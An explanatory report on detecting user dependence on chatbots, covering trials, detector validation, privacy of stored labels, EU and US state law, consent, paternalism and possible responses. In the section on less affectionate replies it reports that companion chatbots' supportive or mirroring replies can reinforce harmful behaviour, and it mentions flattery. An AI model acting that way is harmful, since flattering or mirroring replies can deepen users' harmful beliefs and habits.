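The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also to one of three kinds of conversation. One group received personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Another received practical prompts, such as one about learning to budget, and a third could talk about anything. Everyone could use the account as much as they liked beyond the daily task. Participants answered the ADS-9 and the PCUS at the end of the first week and at the end of the trial.

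Usage correlated with questionnaire scores. When the researchers divided people into ten groups by total time, the heaviest users showed significant increases in emotional dependence and problematic use, and they socialised less. In the full account of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their assigned condition. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also reported more dependence and problematic use.

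That supports usage as a marker, but probably a weak one. Phang and colleagues give a correlation for only one of these outcomes, the change in how much people socialised. Its correlation with total time was −0.217, so time accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change (0.217 squared). The result also doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, and the extra hours were not randomly assigned. The first dependence scores date from the end of week one, so the trial would also have missed any change before then.

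The assigned conversations reveal more about emotional talk. People with personal prompts triggered OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues more often than the other groups. Phang and colleagues summarise an early analysis of the questionnaires that compared people with equal usage time. Those assigned personal conversations were lonelier at the end than those with no set topic, but they reported less emotional dependence and less problematic use. The difference faded among people who used the chatbot for longer.

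Fang and colleagues' revised paper reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, so it no longer supports that conclusion. The revision is easier to trust because the earlier version compared only people with equal usage time. That can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, since the kind of conversation may affect how long people want to talk.

The personal prompts produced more emotional cues, but the questionnaires showed no detectable change in dependence. A detector that counted those cues would still have rated the personal group as more dependent.

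But a marker doesn't have to cause the condition it reveals, just as making a healthy person cough won't give them pneumonia. What people say unprompted could be informative even if talking about a treasured memory on request is harmless. Testing that requires people who choose their own topics, and two-thirds of the conditions in this trial gave them prompts. The prompts may help explain why people with higher initial dependence scores did not trigger more cues, though lonelier people did despite the same prompts. For now, the cues look like better evidence of loneliness than of dependence.

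Among participants who could talk about anything, heavier use came mainly with more casual conversation and small talk. If heavy users are the ones at risk, a detector that looks for signs of distress might miss someone who spends three hours chatting about television.

The trial also shows a problem with using later improvement as a test. On all four outcomes, high initial scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise. As with the heavy voice users, extreme first measurements are partly due to chance. If a company flagged its highest scorers and retested them a month later, their scores would probably look better even if the company had done nothing.

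### Attachment style in ordinary messages

Emotional language may also reflect how someone behaves in all their close relationships. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 168 young adults a 12-item questionnaire about romantic partners. It measures attachment anxiety (which includes fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness). They then used software to count words in categories such as emotion and self-reference across 19,930 short messages from 105 ChatGPT histories.

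People with more anxious attachment used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31) and more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28), but they did not send noticeably more messages (0.05). Avoidant attachment had no clear link to any of the language measures. In a sample of 100 messages from ten highly anxious users, 74 were requests for homework help, technical help or information. Others were personal, such as "Can you please love me?"

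These correlations hold across a group and are of little use for judging any one person. By the same estimate as for phone logs, only about 22% of users in the top tenth for emotional vocabulary would also be in the top tenth for attachment anxiety. Attachment anxiety is also different from dependence. Someone may have worried since childhood about being left, but use ChatGPT twice a week for statistics homework and write "I hate this, I'm so lost" about a matrix. A detector that counted emotional words would come closer to identifying a personality trait than unhealthy dependence.

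Wang and colleagues also asked participants whether they worried about relying on ChatGPT too heavily. Anxiously attached people reported much more emotional engagement with ChatGPT, but not significantly more of this worry. That could mean the people who rely on it most are the least concerned, which would make self-reports a less reliable standard. However, the question was about relying on ChatGPT for tasks, so it may not have measured worry about relying on it emotionally.

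### Predicting depression from Facebook posts

Depression researchers have done something close to what is needed here. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues studied 683 emergency-department patients who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Doctors had diagnosed 114 of them with depression. Using only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, a model distinguished these patients from the others with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is random guessing. That was about as accurate as screening questionnaires judged against medical records.

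Two features of the design are worth copying. The label came from outside the posts, so the study tested more than whether the model agreed with people who read them. The researchers also left out everything written after the diagnosis, so the model couldn't succeed by finding posts that announced it. The label was still imperfect, because many people with depression never see a doctor about it.

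Later work found that such models don't work equally well for everyone. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Sunny Rai and colleagues (2024) found that White Americans with more severe depression used "I" more often, but Black Americans did not. Models also predicted depression poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on posts by Black people. Wang and colleagues found a link between "I" and attachment anxiety in one sample of young adults, so it could easily fail to hold in another group.

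Doctors have no diagnosis of unhealthy chatbot dependence to record, so chatbot researchers can't take labels from medical records in the same way. They would have to produce the labels themselves by interviewing users.

### Testing a detector against interviews

Interviewing a random sample would be the simplest plan, but it would find very few cases. If 0.15% of users are dependent, a sample of 10,000 would include about 15 of them:

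10,000 × 0.0015 = 15

At an hour each, the interviews would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person. If the detector had flagged 12 of the 15 dependent users, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 96%, so the researchers still wouldn't know whether it finds half of dependent users or nearly all of them.

Epidemiologists often study rare conditions with two-phase sampling. They screen a large group cheaply, then interview many of those who seem likely to have the condition and a smaller share of the rest. They weight each interviewed person's results to represent similar people who weren't interviewed.

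Suppose 200,000 users agree to take part, and 300 of them are dependent. The detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Everyone also answers a short questionnaire. Among the people the detector doesn't flag, a strict cutoff on the questionnaire picks out 60% of the dependent ones and 1% of the healthy ones. The researchers can conduct up to 2,000 interviews.

| Group | Users | Dependent | Interviews | Cases found, on average |
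|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 2,267 | 270 | 500 | 60 |
| Not flagged, high questionnaire score | 1,995 | 18 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Not flagged, low questionnaire score | 195,738 | 12 | 500 | 0.03 |

The researchers would find about 69 dependent people in these 2,000 interviews, compared with three in 2,000 interviews with randomly chosen users. Interviewing only the 500 flagged users would cost much less and still give a good estimate of the detector's precision, but it wouldn't show how many dependent people the detector missed.

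Sensitivity is much harder to estimate, even with this design. Each of the 500 people interviewed in the last group represents about 391 people. If none of the 500 were dependent, the estimated sensitivity would be about 94%. If just one were, it would be about 40%. To show that sensitivity was at least two-thirds, the researchers would have to interview about 5,000 people whom neither the detector nor the questionnaire had flagged, and find no cases. An honest report would therefore give a fairly exact figure for precision and a wide range for sensitivity.

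Low participation could bias the results. In the French gambling survey, only 1.1% of the people invited took part. At that rate, a chatbot company would have to invite about 18 million users to get 200,000 participants. People who hide their use from their families might be more likely to refuse, and the detector might do worse on them than on the volunteers.

The interviewers should not know which users the detector flagged, and they should not read any of the conversations. A clinician who knew that the detector had flagged Ruth might hear a problem in "I talk to it most mornings" but treat the same sentence from an unflagged user as small talk. Interviewing flagged and unflagged users in random order would help. It would also help to tell participants that the study includes every kind of user, so that they don't take an invitation as a diagnosis.

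The interviewer should ask about the same months that the records cover, and judge separately whether the person has trouble regulating their use, what harm they have suffered, whether the chatbot plausibly contributed to it, and whether they depend on it for comfort, for tasks or for both. Unless the definition of a case clearly requires impairment, enthusiasts would be counted as cases. To test for task dependence, the interviewer could also ask the person to do something without the chatbot. For example, Ruth could try to write a message to her sister to show whether she still can.

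With the participant's permission, a second interviewer could speak to someone who knows them. The researchers could contact all the participants again a year later to see whether those judged dependent had lost jobs, failed courses or drifted from friends more often than the others. If they hadn't, the interviews would be a doubtful standard too.

As in the Facebook study, researchers should give the detector only messages from before the interview, because an hour of questions about chatbot use is likely to change what people say to their chatbot afterwards. They should also fix the model, the instructions and the threshold in advance, and test them on people whose messages were not used to develop them.

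Besides testing the detector on new users, researchers would need to repeat at least some of the interviews after each major change of model, and at any other company that wanted to use it. A detector that reads both sides of the conversation could otherwise report more dependence after an update that only made the chatbot more affectionate. In the 28-day trial, the engaging voice set off the classifiers for the chatbot's messages more often than the neutral voice did, but the classifiers for users' messages showed no such pattern.

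## What it costs in privacy to remember enough to notice

A detector that passed such a test would still need a lot of data about the people it checked. The most informative signs include users coming back after trying to stop, talking less about tasks and more about feelings, and no longer mentioning friends. To find any of these, a company has to keep months of messages, or notes about them, and link them to one person. The company then holds a conclusion about that person's mental health that she has never disclosed, perhaps because she hasn't reached it herself.

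Ruth typed that she had meant to skip a day. If the company infers from this that she is dependent on a chatbot and stores that conclusion under her name, it has recorded either a sensitive fact she never stated or a damaging mistake about her.

The history also covers people who never used the chatbot. A program can't detect that Ruth has stopped mentioning a friend unless it keeps a record of the people she mentions. That record would include her sister and an account of their quarrel.

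### The life of a label

Suppose a program adds the label "possible dependence" to Ruth's account on 2 April, when she returns from her third failed break in a month.

The label may be wrong from the start. In the earlier example of a million users, 9,985 of the 11,335 people flagged were not dependent, and each would have a record of a problem they don't have. Someone can correct a wrong address by showing a bill, but it's hard to see what evidence Ruth could give that she isn't dependent. She would also have to learn that the label existed before she could dispute it.

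Once the company stores the label, someone can steal it. In 2020, a hacker who had taken patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, demanded money from individual patients and threatened to publish their records. A criminal could use a list of people who seem dependent on a chatbot in the same way. Some of the teenagers who posted about Character.AI described the kind of shame that blackmailers exploit.

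Courts can demand records too. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. A dependence label could be evidence in a more personal dispute, such as a child custody case, or in a case against the company itself. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In a case like that, stored labels might show which users the company thought were in trouble, and when. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it not to create them.

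Other people could learn of the label without going to court. If Ruth used a chatbot that the ambulance service provided, her managers might see the label and take her off nights, although it doesn't measure how well she handles calls. A partner who knows her password might find it in her account. The person most likely to see a teenager's label is a parent, who may then want to read the conversations behind it. The parent of the teenager who tried out different pronouns with a chatbot would learn about that too, which is much more private than how often the teenager used it.

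The company itself may be tempted to use the label for profit. If Ruth kept cancelling and renewing her subscription, a safety team might suspect she was trying to quit, while a marketing team might conclude that a discount would bring her back. Advertisers would pay to reach lonely people at the right moment. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had shared customers' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private.

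If Ruth deletes her conversations, the label may survive because the company stores it separately. Copies may remain in backups, or the company may have used the label to train a newer classifier. Without the conversations, Ruth would find it harder to show that the label was wrong.

### What each design detects and exposes

A company can limit these risks by choosing what it stores, where and for how long. Each choice also affects what a detector can find.

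| Design | What a detector could find | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Signs within one conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance | The current conversation |
| Processing on the user's device | Patterns in whatever history the device holds | Little to the company; a lot to anyone who can unlock the device |
| Stored categories without text | Trends and sudden changes | A sensitive label on an account, with no text to check it against |
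| Short-lived notes | Events that recur before the notes expire | A readable account of the problem, for a limited time |
| Aggregate statistics only | How common the signs are, and whether an update changes them | Little about any one person, unless the groups are small |
| A record the user can see and delete | As much as the user allows | The record itself, to the company and to anyone who opens the account |

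Keeping no memory protects privacy best, but the detector would then miss most of the evidence of failed attempts to stop. It could still detect the compulsive reassurance-seeking that Sharma and colleagues found in very long conversations with Claude.

A program running on Ruth's device could search her history and show the result only to her. In the closest research example, Nguyen and colleagues analysed donated companion chats only with models that they ran locally, replaced names with participant identifiers and paraphrased the excerpts they published. They used their own computers, though, and a user's phone would need a smaller model, which might make more mistakes. If the chatbot itself runs in a data centre, its operator still receives every message, so searching on the device would keep only the result private.

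Phang and colleagues chose to store categories. Their programs made roughly 36 million classifications without anyone reading the underlying conversations. But the researchers linked the categories and users' survey answers to account identifiers, so someone with the right access could connect a category to a user.

Short-lived notes, such as OpenAI's safety summaries about self-harm and violence, limit the loss of privacy, but how soon they expire determines which patterns a detector can find. Ruth's three failed breaks began on 3 March, 19 March and 2 April. If notes lasted ten days, the company would never have notes on more than one break at a time. It would have to keep each note for at least 30 days to have all three at once, and for a year to apply a definition that requires a year of symptoms.

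A company that kept only aggregate statistics could learn whether a new model made reliance more common, but it couldn't tell whether Ruth was dependent. Even aggregate statistics can compromise privacy when a group is small. If they showed that one of twelve dispatchers at a station seemed dependent, her colleagues might guess who it was.

Randomised response would hide even the individual labels from the company. Survey researchers developed this method in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. Each user's phone would work out a label, report it truthfully with a probability of three in four, and otherwise report the opposite. The company could then estimate how many users really had the label:

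share with the label = (share of phones reporting it − 0.25) ÷ 0.5

If 0.15% of users had the label, fewer than one in 200 of the phones reporting it would belong to someone who had it, so a thief would learn almost nothing about any one person. But the random answers would also make such a rare condition hard to measure. With a million phones, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.15% itself. With 100 million phones it would be about 0.017 points, so only the largest companies could use the method for this purpose.

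Unlike the other designs, a record that Ruth can read lets her add that she works nights, which could make the detector both more accurate and fairer. But people who hide their use from themselves or others may delete the entries that matter most, and a controlling partner could insist on reading the record. It would be a mistake to treat those deletions as another sign of dependence, since people with nothing to hide also delete such records.

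Aggregate statistics seem to be enough for companies that want to study dependence. Noticing one person's pattern requires a record that links their conversations. Detection precision can be as low as 12%, which means most flags may be wrong, so it is hard to defend keeping such a record hidden and permanent. A record that users could see, and that expired, would let them correct many of the mistakes.

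### Inferred health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data, including information about mental health, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Because neither diagnostic manual recognises a disorder of chatbot use, a company might argue that a dependence label is not health data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has left little room for that argument. In August 2022, it ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish declarations of interests, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation by naming a spouse. As Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains, the court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" receives the same protection as data that reveals it directly. The CJEU's *Case C‑21/23* (2024) applied similar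 reasoning to orders for medicines from an online pharmacy. These count as health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and it is only probable that the customer will be the one taking it.

A dependence label is also a probable inference about someone's health, so it very likely qualifies. Neither case was about chatbots, and a court could still rule differently on them. But a company couldn't avoid the rule by giving the label a harmless name like "engagement pattern C". Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warns that removing sensitive categories from a database may not be enough if the company still uses proxies or inferences for them.

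Assigning the label would also be profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their health and behaviour. Profiling is not illegal in itself, but people have a right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them significantly. In a 2023 case listed in Eurlexa's record of the regulation, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. If an insurer set Ruth's premium largely by her label, the chatbot company could therefore be responsible for an automated decision even though it never set a price. The same record lists a case about data protection authorities, which can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data without waiting for the person to ask. Most people would not know to ask, because they would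 not know they had a label.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed a position on a package of reforms to the GDPR and other laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing GDPR continues to apply.

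The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, so it doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. The guidelines give the example of a program that analyses the tone of an article, but the same reasoning should apply to private messages.

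A detector that used only the wording of Ruth's messages would therefore fall outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition, but one that measured how hard she hit the keys, or whether her voice shook, could fall within them. Phang and colleagues used only text even for spoken conversations, running their classifiers on transcripts. It's also unclear whether dependence is an emotion. The guidelines exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and do not count identifying that somebody is sick as emotion recognition.

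Outside workplaces and schools, the Act permits biometric emotion recognition but regulates it. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to notify people when they use it, a duty that was not postponed, according to the National Law Review. Stricter duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 under amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the systems subject to the December 2027 date. A system that the Act does not ban may still violate the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so text-based detection is not automatically lawful.

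### State laws in the United States

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, comes close to naming dependence labels, because it protects information about a person's mental health even if a company inferred it from unrelated data with an algorithm. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary to provide a product or service the customer requested. Ruth asked for help with a message to her sister, so the company would struggle to argue that she had requested a check for dependence. Companies also need separate consent to share the data for other purposes and a signed authorisation to sell it, and customers can have it deleted.

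Laws on companion chatbots mostly concern other dangers. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that all 12 states they reviewed require companies to have protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most also require measures to keep chatbots from making minors emotionally dependent. Those measures mainly restrict what the chatbot does, and the paper describes no duty to find users who are already dependent. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026. The other nine start in 2027.

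The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report how many referrals they made, without including personal information about users. People injured by a violation can sue. The law does not mention detecting dependence, but ZwillGen, a law firm, thinks it may require companies to monitor prompts and replies in real time. A company that built such a system could add a check for dependence fairly easily.

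Some states also give companies a reason to keep records of users' conversations. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require stronger measures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and a company can't recognise repetition across conversations without keeping some record. New York's first companion law, which Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) dates to 5 November 2025, gives companies a reason not to keep one. Its definition of an AI companion depends partly on whether the system retains information from earlier interactions, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. A chatbot that kept nothing might therefore escape the duty to detect suicidal thoughts.

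California enacted Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) on 10 September 2026, and most of it applies from 1 July 2027. It requires operators to turn off memory of earlier conversations for users under 18 unless a parent changes the setting. But its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, so a company could argue that it may keep a record of a child's failed attempts to stop using the chatbot. Operators may also store old conversations for 16- and 17-year-olds to resume, as long as they don't use them to build "durable profiles".

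Adam's Law also bars operators from selling children's personal information or using what children reveal about themselves in a chat to target advertising at them, though operators may use the information for safety. Parents can ask to see their child's data. California's privacy law counts inferences about a person's psychological trends as personal information, so a parent could presumably obtain a dependence label. An operator that has notified a parent of a credible suicide threat must keep the conversations that indicate the risk for at least three years, even if it would otherwise have deleted them sooner.

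New York's law for minors, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits companion chatbots from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that is more than twelve hours old or comes from a previous session. Unlike California's law, it has no safety exception. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from using a note that a 16-year-old had tried to stop using it the week before, or even that she had mentioned suicide the previous day. It also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, which limits the chatbot's ability to ask about dependence.

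The ban applies to features that use old information "during" an interaction with the user. A company might argue that it doesn't cover a separate program that reviews conversations afterwards, but the text doesn't settle this. If that argument fails, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law concerns minors, but operators must use an approved method to confirm that a user is an adult before offering the prohibited features, so adults could lose them until they prove their age.

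Several of these laws leave gaps in the workplace. California's and New York's rules for minors exclude chatbots that businesses use internally, and the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't cover text. If Ruth's ambulance service searched dispatchers' messages for signs of dependence, none of these rules would stop it. In Europe the GDPR would still apply, and regulators there doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer.

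### Consent

The simplest answer to the privacy problem is to ask people for their consent. If Ruth understands what the program looks for and wants it to check her messages, there seems to be little reason to stop her. Consent would also satisfy one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data if it were explicit, informed and freely given.

The main objection is that dependent users may be less able to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues' definition of emotional overreliance includes reliance that reduces a person's autonomy. Someone afraid of losing a companion may agree to anything that seems necessary to keep it. A person may also accept the terms when she wants help with spreadsheets and start confiding in the chatbot a year later, when she may have forgotten what she accepted.

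Dependence may weaken a user's consent to having conversations remembered, but it doesn't necessarily invalidate that consent. Doctors accept a problem drinker's agreement to a blood test, and a person who has trouble closing an app can still understand a question about privacy. Dependent users might also refuse more often than others, because they are ashamed or expect the company to restrict their use. No study has compared how the two groups answer.

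A detector that ran only with consent could easily miss half of a company's users. In the survey that supplied Nguyen and colleagues' data, 167 of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI agreed to donate conversations, and 37 of those sent only screenshots of fragments. These people were deciding whether to help researchers, though, and the rate may differ when users decide whether to let a company check them for dependence.

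Consent would mean more if people lost nothing by refusing. A company could offer the same chatbot to people who decline, ask again after a few months, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. But Ruth can't consent on behalf of her sister, and the company would still have to protect the data of those who agreed. Nguyen and colleagues had permission to analyse and publish excerpts, but wrote that "consent does not eliminate the ethical responsibility" of handling such conversations.

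### Logs that companies already hold

Some people would argue that a label exposes nothing new, because the company already has the conversations, and anyone who stole Ruth's messages could infer from them whatever the company's program had. This is partly true. Her messages reveal far more than a two-word label on her account, and a thief could now use a language model to label a whole archive. A company that refused to create labels but kept every transcript indefinitely would still be storing the more sensitive data.

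But a label makes the logs easier to misuse. A thief or a curious employee could find people who seem dependent with a single query instead of searching through millions of conversations. A label is also easier to pass on, since an insurer or advertiser could use a one-word category much more readily than a year of transcripts. Whoever received it would not see the details that might cast doubt on it, such as Ruth's night shifts.

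Under the GDPR, a company needs a purpose and a legal basis for each use of personal data, so storing Ruth's messages to answer them doesn't automatically entitle the company to search them for signs of dependence.

Refusing to look for dependence doesn't necessarily protect users. If a company already analyses its logs to predict who will cancel, its users have lost much of the privacy at stake without becoming any safer. Such a company could make dependence labels less dangerous by storing them apart from its marketing data, barring their use for advertising or customer retention, and deleting each one when the evidence behind it expires.

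## Whether a system should act on what it infers

Even a company that stored its conclusions about Ruth safely would have to decide what to do with them. It could ask her about her mornings, make the chatbot less warm, or lock her out at six o'clock. Ruth might object that the chatbot helps her, and the company would need a reason to trust its program over her.

### When a user says the chatbot helps

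Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill rejects it for competent adults and says society may compel them only to prevent harm to others. He makes an exception when a man steps onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from thinking clearly.

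The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows interference with a self-harming choice only if the choice is substantially involuntary, for example because of ignorance or compulsion, or if a short interruption is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg accepts soft paternalism but rejects hard paternalism, which also allows interference with voluntary choices.

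Suppose Ruth says the chatbot helps her wind down. If she knows the downsides and could stop if she wanted to, restricting her use for her own good would be hard paternalism, even if the lost sleep is bad for her. But if she has tried three times to stop and failed, using the chatbot may help her wind down and still go against her decisions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Helping Ruth keep to a limit she chose would be soft paternalism at most.

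A contented user whose marriage is breaking down over the chatbot is a harder case, because he isn't acting against any wish of his own. On Feinberg's view, the company could tell him what it had noticed and check that he understood, but would then have to leave him alone. His wife may have a complaint, but it would be about harm to her, not to him, so paternalism isn't the issue.

Soft paternalism is easy to abuse. If the company treats its flag as proof that Ruth can't judge her own use, nothing she says can count against the flag, and the company will read even "it helps me" as another symptom. It needs evidence of lost control that doesn't depend on the company disagreeing with her, such as her own report that she tried to stop and couldn't.

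Mill and Feinberg wrote mainly about laws and social pressure, and a company that changes its own product isn't coercing anybody in that sense. Nobody has a right to endearments from software. Because the company designed the endearments, leaving Ruth alone means continuing to expose her to a product that may be part of the problem. Whether the company acts openly matters more, because Ruth can reject a warning but can't argue with a change she doesn't know about.

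### Screening without a treatment

Doctors face a similar question when they look for disease in people who haven't asked for help. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), written by James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner for the World Health Organization, lists ten criteria that a screening programme should meet. The table applies them to a company that searches its users' chat histories for signs of dependence.

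| Criterion, shortened | Dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|
| The problem is important | Yes for some people, but nobody knows how many |
| An accepted treatment exists | No |
| Diagnosis and treatment are available | There are therapists, but no official diagnosis, and many users can't afford care |
| There is a recognisable early stage | Possibly a drift from tasks to feelings, but this is untested |
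| There is a suitable test | Researchers have not checked one against clinical interviews |
| People accept the test | Unknown |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | Poorly, and some people recover without help |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No |
| The cost is proportionate | Automated checks are cheap, but human follow-up is not |
| Screening continues over time | Easy, because the records keep growing |

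The lack of a treatment is the most serious failure. If no response helps, finding dependent users early only gives them a label and its risks. Japan stopped screening infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in 2004, after studies in Germany and Canada found that screening did not reduce deaths and picked up many tumours that would have disappeared by themselves. Similarly, if a widower talks to a chatbot every night and the company intervenes in the second month, it might be treating a reliance that would have eased by itself after six months.

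But a chatbot has to reply when Ruth tells it that she has nobody else to talk to at that hour, whereas a clinic can decline to screen. The criteria are a strong argument against searching every user's history for hidden cases, but they give much less guidance on what the chatbot should say to her.

### Possible responses and their evidence

| Response | What it would mean for Ruth | Cost if the flag is wrong |
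|---|---|---|
| No change | The chatbot helps with the message to her sister as before | None |
| Asking her | It asks whether she is happy with how much she uses it | Brief annoyance or embarrassment |
| Break reminder | A notice appears during a long session | An interruption |
| Encouraging human contact | It suggests ringing her sister in the afternoon | She may feel judged |
| Less affectionate replies | Its answers become more neutral | She loses some comfort without knowing why |
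| Limits | It stops after 20 minutes | She loses support when nobody else is awake |
| Contacting others | The company alerts her sister | It reveals a private matter and may cause another quarrel |

No published trial seems to have tested any of these on people who depend on a chatbot. The available evidence comes from other users and from gambling.

A system can reasonably leave users alone if ordinary use does little harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games. Over three weeks, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. This is mildly reassuring about the many users a detector would flag by mistake. It provides little evidence about dependent users, because the researchers set the daily task and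 three weeks is a short time for a friendship to fade.

Asking is the best-justified option in principle, because Feinberg allows a short interruption to find out whether a choice is voluntary. If Ruth says she has tried to stop and would like help, the company no longer has to rely on its inference.

It is less clear whether talking to people about their habits changes those habits. Jonsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, randomly assigned about 3,000 of the heaviest losers at Norway's state gambling company to a phone call about their spending, a letter, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, their expected losses fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% with no contact. The callers were people, though, and they told customers exactly how much they had lost. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude told users they were compulsively seeking reassurance,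 the users often agreed and kept asking.

Break reminders are already common. OpenAI has added them to long ChatGPT sessions, and California requires companion chatbots to show them to users known to be minors at least every three hours. In gambling, similar messages stop very few people. In a study of 1.6 million sessions, Auer and Griffiths compared two pop-ups that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. A plain message ended 0.67% of the sessions in which it appeared, and one that added facts about how other people play ended 1.39%. Ruth would also never see a reminder set for three hours, because she writes for only 40 minutes.

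OpenAI's main response is to encourage human contact. In its sample conversation, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The chatbot replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply is kind and the question is useful, but the companion trial suggests that people may not lack the desire for company. After one and two weeks, the companion group reported a stronger desire to connect with others than the word-game group did, yet their social interactions did not measurably change.

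In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the same kind of advice both helped and hurt one woman. Her chatbot companion encouraged her to talk to other people about her problems, and she reported that doing so had helped her grow. When it urged her to see a therapist, she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A company that flags a user as dependent can't know from the flag which reaction such advice will get.

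The argument for less affectionate replies is that warmth can make things worse. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) analysed 1,674 conversations between simulated users and Replika, and found that supportive or mirroring replies can unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour. However, in OpenAI's 28-day trial, people given the neutral voice did not end up detectably less dependent than people given the engaging one. The Replika result is a better argument against flattery than against affection, because a chatbot can stop agreeing with a harmful belief without becoming cold.

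Users notice when a companion stops showing affection. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' data, who had earlier told her companion that it had saved her life, complained that it no longer sent her messages, gifts, flowers and poems.

There is little evidence that limiting use helps. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, but there seems to be no published study of how that affected their wellbeing. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that China's 2019 limits on minors had reduced heavy play. They could not separate children's accounts from adults', so a reduction among children might have gone unnoticed. A limit that Ruth sets for herself may work differently, and she would have agreed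 to it.

There seems to be no evidence that contacting other people about a user's dependence has any effect on it. OpenAI notifies trusted contacts and parents only about more acute dangers, such as suicide. Those dangers can justify breaking a user's confidence within the hour, but a concern about possible dependence can usually wait until the user has answered a question about it.

### What OpenAI's scores measure

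OpenAI has published more about how its chatbot replies to dependent users than about how it identifies them. In October 2025, it estimated that an updated model gave about 80% fewer replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance in real use. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model followed the guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

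Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, judging 42% fewer of the new model's answers undesirable, though they compared it with the older GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics they rated, clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. OpenAI calls this fair agreement, but it may be weaker than it sounds, because two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. The 97% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's policy, on a subject where experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

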